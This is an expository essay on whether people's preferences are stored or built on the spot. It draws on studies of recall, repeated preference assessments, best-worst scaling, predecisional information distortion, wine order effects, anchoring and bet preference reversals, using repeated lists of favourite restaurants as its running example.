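Reminders don't always change the final choice. In the three experiments in *Implicit memory*, seeing a familiar brand name beforehand made people more likely to consider the brand but no more likely to choose it. In one experiment, participants received some of the products they selected, so they had a reason to choose carefully. This seems to conflict with Nedungadi's result, but both could be true if, as the Adidas case suggests, a reminder changes the choice only when the person then prefers that brand to everything else they have in mind.

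The wording of a question is also a cue. In *Subcategory vs category fluency*, people asked to list foods or animals produced more words, and different kinds of words, than people asked to list a narrower type of food or animal. The exception was that people could name more bike parts than means of transport. If you ask for favourite restaurants in March and favourite places to eat in April, the change in wording alone may get you different names.

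### One forgetful person on two occasions

Suppose a person's tastes are fixed. They prefer restaurant A to B and B to C, and they always name the best one they remember. They remember A with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.9 each.

| What they remember | Chance | Favourite they name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, with or without the others | 0.5 | A |
| B but not A, with or without C | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | B |
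| Only C | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 | C |
| None of them | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 | No answer |

So they name A 50% of the time and B 45% of the time. If what they remember on one occasion is independent of what they remember on the next, the chance of naming the same restaurant twice is 0.5² + 0.45² + 0.045² = 0.45. The other 55% of the time, their two answers differ.

That is more disagreement than you would get from someone who liked two restaurants equally and tossed a coin each time. Yet this person is sure that A is better than B, and would pick A every time if asked to choose between them.

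The 55% figure assumes that recall on the second occasion is independent of recall on the first, which is almost certainly false. A restaurant you walk past every day is easier to remember in both March and April than one you last visited on holiday. You would also probably write both lists in the same place, with the same things around to remind you. And anyone who names A on the first occasion is more likely to think of it on the second.

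These effects could remove most of the disagreement. Suppose half the people in a group always remember A and the other half never do, so the recall rate for A is still 0.5. The first half name A both times. The second half usually name B, and only about 18% of them change their answer, so the disagreement over the whole group is 9%. Data from groups who answered once, like those in the McDonald's experiment, would look the same whether recall differed between people or varied from one occasion to the next.

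In the 9% case, half of the group never name the restaurant they like best, and most of that half give the same wrong answer twice. A match between two lists is therefore weak evidence that either list is right.

Recall can also differ between occasions more than it would if each were an independent toss. If you forgot A at first and a friend mentions it in week 3, you are likely to remember it in week 5, when you would otherwise have forgotten it again.

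### What forgetting does to a list of ten

The same reasoning applies to a whole list. Suppose someone has a fixed ranking of all the restaurants they know, remembers each one with probability 0.9, and writes down the best ten they remember. If recall is independent, two such lists will share 8.5 restaurants on average. With a recall probability of 0.7, they will share 6.3. So fairly ordinary forgetting can change two or three names out of ten even if the person's tastes stay the same.

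Forgetting and response noise change repeated lists in different ways. Noise mostly swaps restaurants that are close in value. Forgetting never reverses the order of two restaurants that are on both lists, because the person's ranking is fixed, but it can add a new name near the top. It can also remove restaurants the person still remembers.

In the pair of lists where K, L and M replaced H, I and J, K arrived in fifth place, which was very hard to explain as noise. But if the writer forgot K, L and M in week 1, remembering them in week 5 would push the three lowest restaurants, H, I and J, off the list. Forgetting three restaurants once would therefore account for all six changes of name. Noise would easily explain the remaining changes, which were swaps between neighbours.

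*The Roles of Knowledge and Memory in Generating Top-10 Lists* (Lee, Liu and Steyvers, 2015) found a similar pattern for lists of facts. Twenty people wrote top-ten lists from memory on ten topics, such as the most watched TV shows in the US. They then saw the true top 50 in alphabetical order and revised their lists. Each topic had a correct list, so the researchers could tell whether seeing the top 50 helped. They measured errors with a version of the Kendall distance for top-ten lists.

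Participants mostly kept an item in its place or removed it, and rarely moved it. Forgetting would produce this pattern, but they could also see their first list while they revised it, which probably discouraged them from reordering it.

The reminder helped a great deal with TV shows, films, athletes, brands and college basketball teams, but did little for countries, cities, cars or food chains. The improvement was 2.3 standard deviations for TV shows and 0.5 for food chains. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of items people could have considered, since there are many more TV shows than makes of car.

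Forgetting distorts a list more when the forgotten items belong on it, so the result for food chains is compatible with the McDonald's experiment. Lee and colleagues asked which chains had the highest sales, and people find those chains easiest to remember. Forgetting In-N-Out does no harm to a list of the biggest chains, but it does a lot of harm to a list of favourites if In-N-Out is your favourite.

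Choosing favourite restaurants is probably more like choosing favourite TV shows than favourite makes of car. There are dozens of candidates of many kinds, and a person may have visited some of the best only once.

### Favourites from youth and from last month

When people list their favourites, some memories tend to come to mind more readily than others. Researchers asked participants to name three favourite books, three films and three records, and to say when they had first come across each one. Many were recent discoveries, and many others dated from the participants' youth. Memories of personal events are also unusually common from adolescence and early adulthood, a pattern psychologists call the reminiscence bump.

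Recent discoveries were most common among favourite books, and the bump was largest for records. The researchers attributed this to repetition, since people read a book two or three times at most but play a record over and over, which keeps it in memory. They concluded that people store experiences from their youth more strongly to begin with, and that returning to them later makes the bump bigger.

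It is hard to say whether these are failures of memory or real preferences. Lamont and Loveday raised the same doubt about the songs on *Desert Island Discs*. Playing a record often could make you both like it more and remember it more easily. An experiment like the one on fast food could help separate liking from memory by giving some people a long list of records to choose from.

The two periods should also affect repeated lists differently. A record you have loved for thirty years will probably be on your list in both March and April. A novel you finished last week may be on the first list because you have just read it, but drop off a year later after you have read ten more. So lists of favourite books should change faster than lists of favourite records, though nobody seems to have tested this by asking the same people twice.

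Some people eat at the same restaurant every week, much as they might replay a record, while others rarely visit the same place twice.

### Remembering reasons as well as names

In the model of forgetful choosers, memory affects only which options a person considers. Once they have thought of Chick-fil-A, its value to them is already settled. In query theory, memory also affects the value itself.

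Eric Johnson and two colleagues developed the theory to explain the endowment effect, in which people ask for more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. As in Weber and Johnson's account, people ask themselves questions about the object's good and bad points. They think of more answers to the first question, and those answers make it harder to think of answers to the next. Buyers and sellers ask the same questions, but sellers begin with reasons to keep the object and buyers with reasons not to buy it, so they arrive at different prices.

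To test this, the researchers had people write down their thoughts in the order they occurred. They scored the order from 1, if all the thoughts that raised the object's value came first, to -1, if they all came last. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. Buyers also tended to begin with the good points, but less strongly than sellers. The simplest version of the theory implies a larger difference.

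Changing the order of the questions gave stronger evidence. When the researchers told people to start with the question they would normally leave until later, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices shrank or disappeared. The object and the questions were the same, so a stored price shouldn't have depended on which question came first.

A rival explanation of the endowment effect is that people dislike bad deals. A seller who cares little for a mug may still refuse to sell it for less than the shop price. In seven experiments, other researchers reduced or removed the effect by bringing market prices closer to what the object was worth to the people trading it. This makes the effect a less certain guide to how people form preferences in general, but it doesn't explain why changing the order of the questions should matter.

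Query theory implies that you could remember all sixty restaurant names and still rank them differently in week 5. If you think of the trattoria's pasta first, you may have trouble recalling its slow service. But after a long wait there last Friday, you may think of the service first.

Aldrovandi and Heussen (2011), in *Preference stability and memory*, argue that memory is too changeable to be the source of stable preferences. In one trial they cite, doctors left the instrument in place for about two extra minutes at the end of some patients' colonoscopies, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come just before. The milder ending led these patients to remember the whole procedure as less painful than patients who had the shorter version did, even though they had experienced more discomfort in total. They were also more likely to follow advice to come back for screening.

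The example shows that memories can be a poor record of an experience, but not that they are unstable. A patient could hold the same mistaken memory for years and make the same choice every time. Aldrovandi and Heussen also write mainly about attitudes to risk, and people may have firmer memories of their favourite foods.

Some evidence suggests that the value people place on a food shifts even over a series of choices. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* includes cases where people chose between the same two foods more than once, and their choices didn't fit a fixed value for each food. One of the datasets gave less clear results, and hunger may have played a part, since a snack can lose its appeal as people fill up. But everyone in that research could see the options, so they can't have changed their answers by forgetting them.

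## Ranking the same fixed set of items again

Suppose you give someone a printed list of twenty restaurants and ask them to rank all of them, once in March and once in April. Unlike someone naming ten favourites from memory, they can't leave out a restaurant because they forgot it. Any difference between the two rankings should then come from response noise, a different context or a change in taste.

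A fixed set is also easier to score because every restaurant has a rank both times, so nobody has to drop restaurants or guess the rank of a missing one.

Memory still has some influence, because people ranking restaurants from a list of names have to remember what they think of each one. Researchers can reduce this effect by showing people the items themselves, such as toys, snacks or paintings.

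### Toys, foods and activities

Behaviour analysts do this as part of their work. They teach children and adults with autism or intellectual disabilities, often with small rewards, so they need to know which toys, foods or activities each person wants. In the paired format, they offer every possible pair of items, one pair at a time, and rank the items by how often the person chose them. In another format, they lay out all the items at once and remove each one after the person picks it, so the order of picking is the ranking. People normally get to eat or play with what they pick.

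*Some Determinants of Changes in Preference Over Time* (Hanley, Iwata and Roscoe, 2006) repeated such assessments of leisure activities over three to six months with ten adults with developmental disabilities. Preferences were relatively stable for eight of the ten, whereas earlier research had mostly found that preferences varied a lot. *Stability of daily preference across multiple individuals* (Kelley, Shillingsburg and Bowen, 2016) tested 21 children on ten consecutive days and also concluded that preferences were fairly stable. *An Evaluation of Preference Stability Within MSWO Preference Assessments* (Melanson, 2021) reports that 16 of those children had an average correlation above 0.58, a common cut-off for calling preferences stable.

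That cut-off is lenient. With eight items, rho is 1 − S/84, where S is the sum of the squared changes in rank. If a child's favourite fell to sixth place and the five items below it each moved up one, S would be 30 and rho would be 0.64. Two random orders of eight items would reach 0.6 only about 6% of the time, so a child who passes probably likes some of the items more than others, but their favourite may have changed.

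Melanson also had thirteen children with autism, aged two to five, work through the same four toys and four foods five times in one sitting. For ten of them, at least three of the four comparisons between one round and the next reached 0.6. Two of those ten fell below 0.6 when Melanson compared the last round with the first, which could mean that small changes had added up. A child who has eaten a biscuit in every round may want the next one less. But another child showed the opposite pattern, and with only eight items some of this is probably chance. The toys and foods were also each child's favourites from an earlier assessment, so many may have been nearly tied.

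### What happens over a year

Butler and Graff (2021), in *Stability of Preference and Reinforcing Efficacy*, assessed four people with developmental disabilities every month for a year, testing foods, leisure items and kinds of social attention separately. The first two columns of figures are their average rank correlations. The last two are rough calculations from those averages, using the same reasoning as Heise's method for separating noise from change.

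| Items | Month to month | After 12 months | Implied reliability | Implied stability over 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Social attention | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Leisure items | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The calculation assumes that tastes drift at a steady rate. If R is the reliability and S is the stability over one month, the monthly correlation is R × S and the twelve-month correlation is R × S¹². Dividing the second by the first gives S¹¹. The eleventh root of that is S, and dividing the monthly correlation by S gives R.

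The low monthly correlation for social attention seems to be mostly due to noise. The leisure rankings were less noisy, but after a year they had little in common with the original ones, which suggests that the participants' tastes had changed. The food rankings had relatively little noise and stayed fairly similar over the year. None of these estimates is precise, because there were only four participants.

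Other studies found broadly the same difference between food and leisure. Butler (2018), in *Evaluating the stability of preference over time*, describes a study in which 22 adults with intellectual disabilities did two assessments of leisure items, 12 to 20 months apart. The median rank correlation was 0.11, barely better than chance. In two studies of food preferences among people with autism, the average correlation was 0.66 after six months and 0.46 after twelve.

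Some of the gap may come from the method. The leisure study with 22 adults measured how long people spent with each item instead of asking them to choose. In *A Comparison of Preference-Assessment Methods* (2016), which tested six people with four methods, rankings were less repeatable when participants could use the items freely than when they had to choose, possibly because someone who spends the whole session on one puzzle gives no information about the other items.

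*A systematic review of research on stability of preference assessment outcomes* (MacNaul, 2021) covers 20 studies that repeated an assessment at least a day later. Preferences were most stable when the assessments were 8 to 30 days apart and used the paired format. The four-week gap in the restaurant test falls within that range. But the studies tested different people with different items, so the gap itself may not explain the greater stability. The paired format's advantage makes sense because, with ten items, each appears in nine pairs, so a single odd choice has little effect on its rank.

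### Moving the rankings on purpose

Hanley and colleagues, who had been measuring changes in preference, tried to cause them in two of their participants. They gave long daily access to favourite activities to make those less attractive, and paired unpopular activities with food and attention to make those more attractive. The rankings shifted as intended.

McAdam (2005) found that toys rose in the rankings after researchers withheld them, and fell after participants had played with them until they lost interest. This happened both with people with developmental disabilities and with typically developing preschool children.

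These changes are too systematic to be response noise, but some are hardly changes of taste either. Someone who had noodles for lunch may rank the noodle shop lower that afternoon and put it back on top by the weekend. Such temporary changes are hard to distinguish from noise using Heise's method, so some of the unreliability in the table may come from people getting bored with things and then wanting them again.

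A changed ranking doesn't always matter in practice. The second study in *A Comparison of Preference-Assessment Methods* compared the favourite from a person's first assessment with their current favourite, and the two worked equally well as rewards. You would expect this if the old and new favourites had been nearly tied all along.

### How far these results carry over

These figures may not apply well to adults ranking restaurants. The samples are small, and many of the participants were young children, whose tastes may change quickly as they grow. Staff often control when people in these studies can have their favourite things, so boredom and deprivation could affect them more than they would affect someone who can eat out whenever they like. Melanson notes that some children may not yet have learned to look over a whole row of items before picking one, which would add noise.

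On the other hand, the method only requires people to choose, so it doesn't depend on how well they can describe their tastes. McAdam's results also suggest that at least some causes of change are the same in other children.

Crawford, Godbey and Crouter, in *The stability of leisure preferences*, surveyed 126 married couples shortly after their weddings in 1981 and again in 1983. Their preferences for particular leisure activities were positively correlated over the two years, but with that many people, even a weak correlation would be statistically significant. For adults in general, it seems safer to rely on the broad pattern, that agreement falls as the time between measurements grows, than on any particular correlation.

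### Everyday choices and confidence

People are very consistent when the choice is simple and familiar. In *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, Koriat (2012) asked 41 students at the University of Haifa 60 questions, such as whether they would rather visit Jerusalem or Tel Aviv, use a pen or a pencil, or adopt a dog or a cat. They answered the full set five times over two sessions a week apart. Excluding one question that almost everyone always answered the same way, students repeated their first answer 97% of the time.

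All but one of the students changed at least one answer, and at least one student changed their answer on 55 of the 59 questions, so the other 3% wasn't due to a few erratic students or badly worded questions. If each of the 45 pairs in a list of ten came out the same way 97% of the time, you would still expect one or two reversals, which could change the ranking. The students may also have remembered some of their earlier answers, since they went through the questions several times on the same day.

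The students had some idea of which answers would last. Koriat found that their first-round confidence averaged 82 for answers they went on to repeat at least twice in the next four rounds, compared with 51 for those they repeated once or never. They had also taken longer over the answers that didn't last, at 7.6 seconds instead of 4.4. In the restaurant test, you could write down how sure you are of each place's position, then check whether the places you were unsure about are the ones that move.

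Koriat proposes that people have a pool of considerations in memory for each question and draw only a few of them each time they answer. In his simulations, they draw at most seven and stop early if three in a row favour the same option. People feel confident when most of the considerations they drew agree.

A simpler version shows how this can produce both stable and unstable answers. Suppose 90% of your considerations favour the dog, and you draw three at random, then go with the majority. You will choose the dog 97% of the time, and your answers on two occasions will match 95% of the time. If only 70% of them favour the dog, you will choose it 78% of the time and your answers will match 66% of the time.

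On this account, people construct every answer, but they usually reach the same one because the pool of considerations they sample from changes slowly. This account fits the results well, but so does a fixed preference with noise. If you like dogs and cats almost equally, you will feel unsure and may well answer differently next time, whether or not you sampled any considerations.

Varying the time between two identical choices is more informative. If people's values are fixed and the noise is independent each time, their choices should match equally often however long the gap. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people who saw the same two snacks twice in one session were less likely to make the same choice when more trials came in between. This suggests that their preferences drifted during the session, although people might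 also remember a recent choice better and repeat it.

### Picking the best and the worst

Ranking twenty restaurants takes a lot of work, much of it spent ordering places you neither love nor hate. Best-worst scaling avoids this by having people pick only the best and the worst from a few items at a time.

Suppose you see restaurants A, B, C and D, and pick A as the best and D as the worst. Those two answers give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. You then see other sets of four until each restaurant has appeared several times. A simple score for each restaurant is the number of times you picked it as best minus the number of times you picked it as worst.

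In three experiments from 2025, Liang, of UNSW Sydney, compared best-worst scaling with ordinary ranking. The two methods gave similar preferences overall, but best-worst scaling was better at separating the middling options. It was also more repeatable, even when people did the task again minutes later.

The short gap matters because hardly anyone's tastes change within a few minutes. A ranking that is less repeatable than another measure over that time is probably noisier. So when someone's two rankings differ after four weeks, some of the difference would probably have appeared even if they had done both on the same afternoon.

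Best-worst scaling benefits from asking about each item several times. If one answer has a reliability of 0.60, the average of four such answers with independent errors has a reliability of 0.86. A person's scores could therefore be more repeatable with best-worst scaling even if their preferences were no firmer. In a study of first impressions of faces, Sutherland, Rhodes and their co-authors found that individuals' best-worst scores were more repeatable than their ratings and better predicted their choices in another task.

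### Agreement beyond chance

Best-worst answers can still change a lot. Xiong, Dalziel and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-Y-3L Best-Worst Scaling Choices*, surveyed 1,000 adolescents and 1,006 adults in Spain. Each question described a state of health by five aspects: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and worry or sadness. People picked the best and worst of the five. About three days later, 323 of the adolescents and 470 of the adults answered the same questions again.

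Both groups picked the same best aspect 57% of the time. To judge that number, you need to know how often the answers would match by luck, which is what Cohen's kappa takes into account:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that answers match no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always match. If people chose each of the five aspects equally often, chance agreement would be 20%, and kappa would be (0.57 - 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.46. Xiong and colleagues also report 0.46 for both groups. For the worst aspect, kappa was 0.41 for adults and 0.39 for adolescents. By the usual convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate".

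Applying the same formula to Koriat's 97%, with chance agreement of 50% for two options, gives 0.94. Familiarity may explain part of the large gap between 0.46 and 0.94. Most people have often used pens and pencils, but few have had to decide whether moderate pain is worse than being unable to wash themselves. This fits Slovic's view that people construct preferences mainly when the options are complex and unfamiliar. But the health options may also have been closer in value, and Koriat's students had more chance to remember their answers.

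Although more than 40% of individual answers changed, the group results were almost identical. In both groups, the correlation between how often people chose each option as best in the first survey and in the second was above 0.99. Changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would have thought that preferences had hardly changed.

People who took longer over the first survey gave more consistent answers. They may have thought more carefully, or some of the faster respondents may have clicked without reading. Xiong and colleagues also suggest that the first survey could have made people think about health in new ways, changing some people's preferences before the second.

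### The top, the bottom and the middle

The middle of a ranking should move more than the ends. An item in the middle can go up or down, while the top one can only fall. Middle items are also likely to be closer together in how much you like them. If your liking for ten restaurants roughly follows a bell curve, the gap between first and second is on average about twice the gap between fifth and sixth, so noise reverses the middle pair more often.

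The evidence on whether people rank the same items the same way twice is mostly indirect. Liang found that rankings work less well for middling options. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*, Vo, Woode and Chen asked members of the Australian public about 20 considerations in the use of AI in healthcare, then repeated the survey six months later. The most important considerations, such as avoiding harm, and the least important, such as promoting innovation, were similar both times. But these results were for the group as a whole, and the analysis included only the 316 people who said their attitudes to AI hadn't changed.

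Xiong and colleagues found that people were somewhat less consistent about which aspect was worst than about which was best, and they cite earlier studies with the same result.

A list of ten favourites differs from a full ranking because the item in tenth place still has others below it. Someone who knows sixty restaurants probably likes the tenth, eleventh and twelfth about equally. If their liking for the sixty follows a bell curve, the gap between first and second is about six times the gap between tenth and eleventh. So you would expect the last few names on the list to change often, even for someone whose tastes are fixed and who never forgets a restaurant.

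### Ratings of art and gambles

People's answers are also more repeatable for some kinds of items than for others. Deng (2022), in *The Idiosyncrasy of Preferences Across Domains*, had two groups of 100 people rate the attractiveness of 42 gambles twice in one session. The gambles were pie charts showing the chances of winning or losing various amounts. One group also rated 42 faces twice, and the other rated 42 abstract artworks twice.

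| Items | Correlation with own earlier ratings | Correlation with the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambles | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Faces | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Abstract art | 0.63 | 0.37 |

People were less consistent about art than about gambles, and some were hardly consistent at all. The correlation between a person's earlier and later ratings of the art ranged from -0.33 to 0.96. But the average person's ratings were much closer to their own earlier ratings than to the group's. This is good evidence of personal taste, even though the ratings were noisy and people had probably never seen most of the pictures before.

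For gambles, the group's ratings predicted a person's answers about as well as that person's own earlier ratings did. Most people probably rated them by a similar rule, such as looking for a good chance of winning and a small loss. They can't have had a stored preference for a gamble they had never seen, so they must have worked out their first rating on the spot. If they used the same rule the second time, they would have given much the same answer without having to remember the first.

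People's rankings can therefore be highly repeatable even if they construct their preferences when asked. That repeatability can also depend on keeping the question the same. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's research, some people chose one bet but priced the other higher. They might have done so every time, in which case their answers to each question would be perfectly repeatable, but the two questions would give opposite rankings.

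## A restaurant choice reversed by the order of information

If people have a stored ranking of restaurants, they should choose the same one whatever order they read the facts in. Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006) tested this in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*. They found out which of two restaurants each person preferred, then rearranged the facts to steer them towards the other, and most people chose it.

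### How the experiment worked

Participants knew the restaurants only from written descriptions of things like the atmosphere, the parking and the dishes. In the first session, each person did three things:

1. They chose between restaurants A and B. Suppose they chose A.
2. They chose between B, the loser, and a third restaurant, C.
3. They changed the description of C until it was exactly as attractive as B. Call the new version C′.

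Since they preferred A to B, and C′ was as good as B, they should have preferred A to C′. They hadn't yet compared A with C′ directly, so they couldn't remember the answer.

Two weeks later the participants made that comparison, with new names for both restaurants. According to Perfors in *Making bad choices, again*, the researchers merged the nine original attributes into six, partly so that people wouldn't recognise the restaurants. They put the attribute that most favoured C′ first and its second most favourable attribute last. In between, they paired the attributes that most favoured A with neutral or weaker ones, to make A's advantages less noticeable. They worked out a separate order for each participant, because people disagree about what makes a restaurant good.

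Each person also made a control choice between two restaurants from another set of three. One was again inferior by the person's own earlier judgements, but the researchers hadn't arranged the facts to favour it.

With the rearranged facts, 62% of people chose the inferior restaurant, compared with 41% in the control choice. People were as confident when they chose the inferior restaurant as when they chose the better one, and their reports of whether they had been biased were unrelated to how biased they were.

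### What to compare the 62% with

The control choice is a better guide than a coin toss to what people would have chosen without the rearrangement. Against that baseline, the order of the facts added 21 percentage points, taking the share from 41% to 62%. Comparing 62% with the 50% expected from a coin toss would give only 12 points. Without the rearrangement, 59% of people would have stuck with the restaurant they preferred. If the rearrangement pushed nobody back towards their favourite, it moved 21 of every 59 such people, or about 36%.

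The same comparison shows that about two-thirds of the people who chose the inferior restaurant would have done so anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the strict retrieval view, under which the control figure should be close to zero. The control figure is also far higher than the 3% of answers that Koriat's students changed when they chose between items such as pens and pencils.

Noise could explain the 41%, though. In Thurstone's model, if the true gap between the restaurants is 0.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, a person picks the better one 71% of the time, and two of their answers disagree 41% of the time. A gap that small wouldn't be surprising, since people knew the restaurants only from short descriptions. The rewording and any mistakes in matching C′ to B would add more noise.

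Noise can't easily explain the 62%. If a person's preference is fixed and the noise is equally likely to favour either restaurant, the chance that their second choice contradicts their first is never above 50%, and reaches 50% only if they like both equally. For most people to choose against their earlier judgement, something has to push them in that direction. Because 50% is the most that noise could produce, it is the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of the order.

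It is unclear when people made the control choice. *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, the Stanford Center on Longevity's summary of the experiment, puts it in the first session. If so, the 41% measures inconsistency within one sitting, and the two-week delay could account for some of the extra 21 points. It seems more likely that people made both choices in the second session, since the first was for working out which restaurants they preferred.

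### How an early leader changes the reading of later facts

The proposed explanation is that people start to lean towards one option before they finish reading, then interpret each new fact as slightly more favourable to it than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this predecisional information distortion.

A made-up example shows how it can reverse a choice. Suppose a trattoria has four advantages over a bistro, each worth 1 point to you, and the bistro has two advantages, worth 2 points and 1 point. The trattoria should win by 4 to 3. Now suppose you shift every fact by half a point towards whichever restaurant is ahead, and you read the facts in this order:

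| Fact | True value | Value as you read it | Who is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Bistro, 2 | Bistro, 2 | Bistro by 2 |
| 2 | Trattoria, 1 | Trattoria, 0.5 | Bistro by 1.5 |
| 3 | Trattoria, 1 | Trattoria, 0.5 | Bistro by 1 |
| 4 | Trattoria, 1 | Trattoria, 0.5 | Bistro by 0.5 |
| 5 | Trattoria, 1 | Trattoria, 0.5 | Level |
| 6 | Bistro, 1 | Bistro, 1 | Bistro by 1 |

The bistro wins by a point. If you had read the trattoria's four advantages first, the trattoria would have won by 3.5.

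In *How persuasive messages can influence behavior without awareness*, Russo and Chaxel (2010) measured an effect of roughly half a point on a nine-point scale. They asked students to choose between two beach resorts, Club Zephyr and Club Helios, for spring break. The students read five short passages comparing the resorts, which the researchers had rewritten until they favoured neither. After each passage, students rated which resort it favoured and said which was ahead. Some also watched a television commercial for each resort, either before or after the passages. Zephyr's had more emotional appeal.

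| When students saw the commercials | Chose Club Zephyr | Average distortion towards the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the passages | 68% | 1.02 |
| After the passages | 52% | 0.41 |
| Never | 49% | 0.47 |

Students who saw the commercials first, followed by five neutral passages, chose Zephyr as often as another group who saw only the commercials, even though the passages should have diluted the commercials' effect. They didn't seem to notice the extra influence. When they divided 100 points of importance among everything they had seen, they gave the commercials 19.2 points, compared with 18.9 from the students who saw the commercials last.

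Each group had just 44 or 45 students, and the difference between 68% and 52% was only marginally significant. The difference in distortion was clearer. Giving ratings might have encouraged people to take sides early, but 69% of a group who saw the commercials first and gave no ratings along the way also chose Zephyr. *Leader-Driven Primacy* (Carlson, Meloy and Russo, 2006) likewise found that the order of product information influenced choices even when people didn't have to say which brand was ahead.

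Some apparent distortion could be real taste. A student who likes quiet places might find that several passages favour the same resort, and would then seem biased towards it. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015), a review of this research, describes a study that avoided this problem by making some of the facts about two apartments identical, such as that both had newly renovated interiors. People still rated the identical facts as more favourable to whichever apartment they were leaning towards, and these ratings helped to predict their final choice.

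In the experiments reported in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, people privately formed a preference and then distorted later facts to suit it, even when they didn't have to make a choice. This distortion was about twice as large as the better-known kind that follows a decision, when people exaggerate the merits of what they have already chosen.

DeKay reports that changing the order of information typically moves choices by 20 to 30 percentage points, so the 21-point shift in the restaurant experiment is within the usual range. Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove the distortion. But in one study of physicians making diagnoses, later information had more influence than early information, and in another the order made no difference.

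DeKay describes an experiment in which the distortion disappeared when people studied detailed descriptions of the attributes before they began to choose. This suggests that a preference will resist this kind of manipulation when people have already decided how much an attribute such as parking matters to them, because they are then less likely to distort a fact about it.

The participants in the restaurant experiment had never eaten at any of the restaurants, so they had to construct even their first preference from the descriptions. This limits what the experiment can show about a list of favourites. The result is most relevant to restaurants a person has visited once or only heard about.

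### Order effects when every glass holds the same wine

Order also matters when people taste things instead of reading about them. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, gave 142 people between two and five glasses of wine each, one at a time, and asked for their favourite at the end. Each person's glasses all held the same wine, though the participants thought they were comparing different wines of the same grape variety.

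There was no reason to prefer one glass over another, so random answers would have favoured each equally often. Instead, about 70% of the people who tasted two glasses preferred the first. In longer sequences, the first glass also had an advantage over the next few. Among people who knew more about wine, the last glass also did well in sequences of four or five.

Mantonakis and colleagues explain both patterns with a model in which people compare each new glass with their favourite so far, and the new one has a 30% chance of winning. With five glasses, the first has to survive four comparisons, which happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. The last has to win only one comparison, so people choose it 30% of the time. The second has to beat the first and then survive three more comparisons, so people choose it only 10% of the time. People who know less about wine may compare less carefully after a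 few glasses, which would explain why the last glass had no advantage with them.

This is a very clear case of a constructed preference, because there was no difference in the wine, so people could not have used a stored preference to choose. It doesn't show how large the effect would be if one wine were much better than the other. Presumably it would be smaller.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

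An arbitrary starting point can also affect how much people say something is worth. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, in a procedure that gave them a reason to answer honestly.

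The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students whose numbers were in the top half offered 57% to 107% more than those in the bottom half. For a cordless keyboard, the top fifth offered an average of $56 and the bottom fifth $16.

Each student's prices were sensible relative to one another, though. Nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the highly rated wine than for the cheaper one. The title refers to this combination of an arbitrary overall price level and a coherent order. Someone who saw only one student's prices would have had no reason to doubt that they came from a stored set of values.

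Later experiments have mostly found weaker effects. Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Anchoring and Cognitive Ability*, found that social security digits affected what people would pay, but less than in the original experiment. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak or no effects for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

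So the keyboard figures are probably a poor guide to how far an irrelevant number can move prices in general. They also concern prices, which a list of favourites doesn't need. If an anchor raises your valuation of every restaurant by half, your top ten stays the same.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

For the order itself to change, the influence has to affect some options more than others. Lichtenstein and Slovic found such a case in 1971, in the experiments on bets that led them to the construction view. Researchers have used this pair of bets in several experiments since:

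- The safer bet gives you a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet gives you an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

On average they are worth almost exactly the same:

(35 × $4 − 1 × $1) / 36 = $3.86

(11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50) / 36 = $3.85

When people choose between bets like these, many take the safer one. But many of the same people state a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. The opposite, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, is much less common.

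Suppose someone prefers the safer of two bets when choosing between them, but prices it at $3.75 and the riskier one at $5. They own the riskier bet and agree to swap it for your safer one. You then buy the safer bet from them for $3.75 and sell them the riskier one for $5, assuming they would also pay what they say it is worth. They now have the bet they started with and $1.25 less.

A common explanation is that the form of the answer affects which part of the bet people focus on most. A price is in dollars, so people setting one may start from the $16 prize and not lower it enough to account for the poor odds. When people choose directly between the bets, an almost certain win is more attractive. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the reversals came from careless experiments and tried to eliminate them with stricter controls and real money, but the reversals persisted.

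If people used one stored ordering of preferences both to choose between options and to price them, their choices and prices should agree, apart from noise. For decades, many psychologists took the reversals as evidence that no such ordering exists.

### Can noise explain the reversals?

Noise alone will make some people choose one bet and price the other higher. Researchers usually argued against this explanation on the grounds that noise should produce reversals in both directions about equally often, whereas one direction is far more common. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that this argument depends on choices and prices being equally noisy.

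In their simplest case, you choose between a lottery that is worth $14 to you and a certain $12. If the noise in your choices has a standard deviation of $4, you will take the $12 by mistake 31% of the time. If the noise in your valuations has a standard deviation of $2, you will price the lottery below $12 16% of the time. You would seem more cautious when choosing than when pricing, which is the usual finding, even though your preference never changed.

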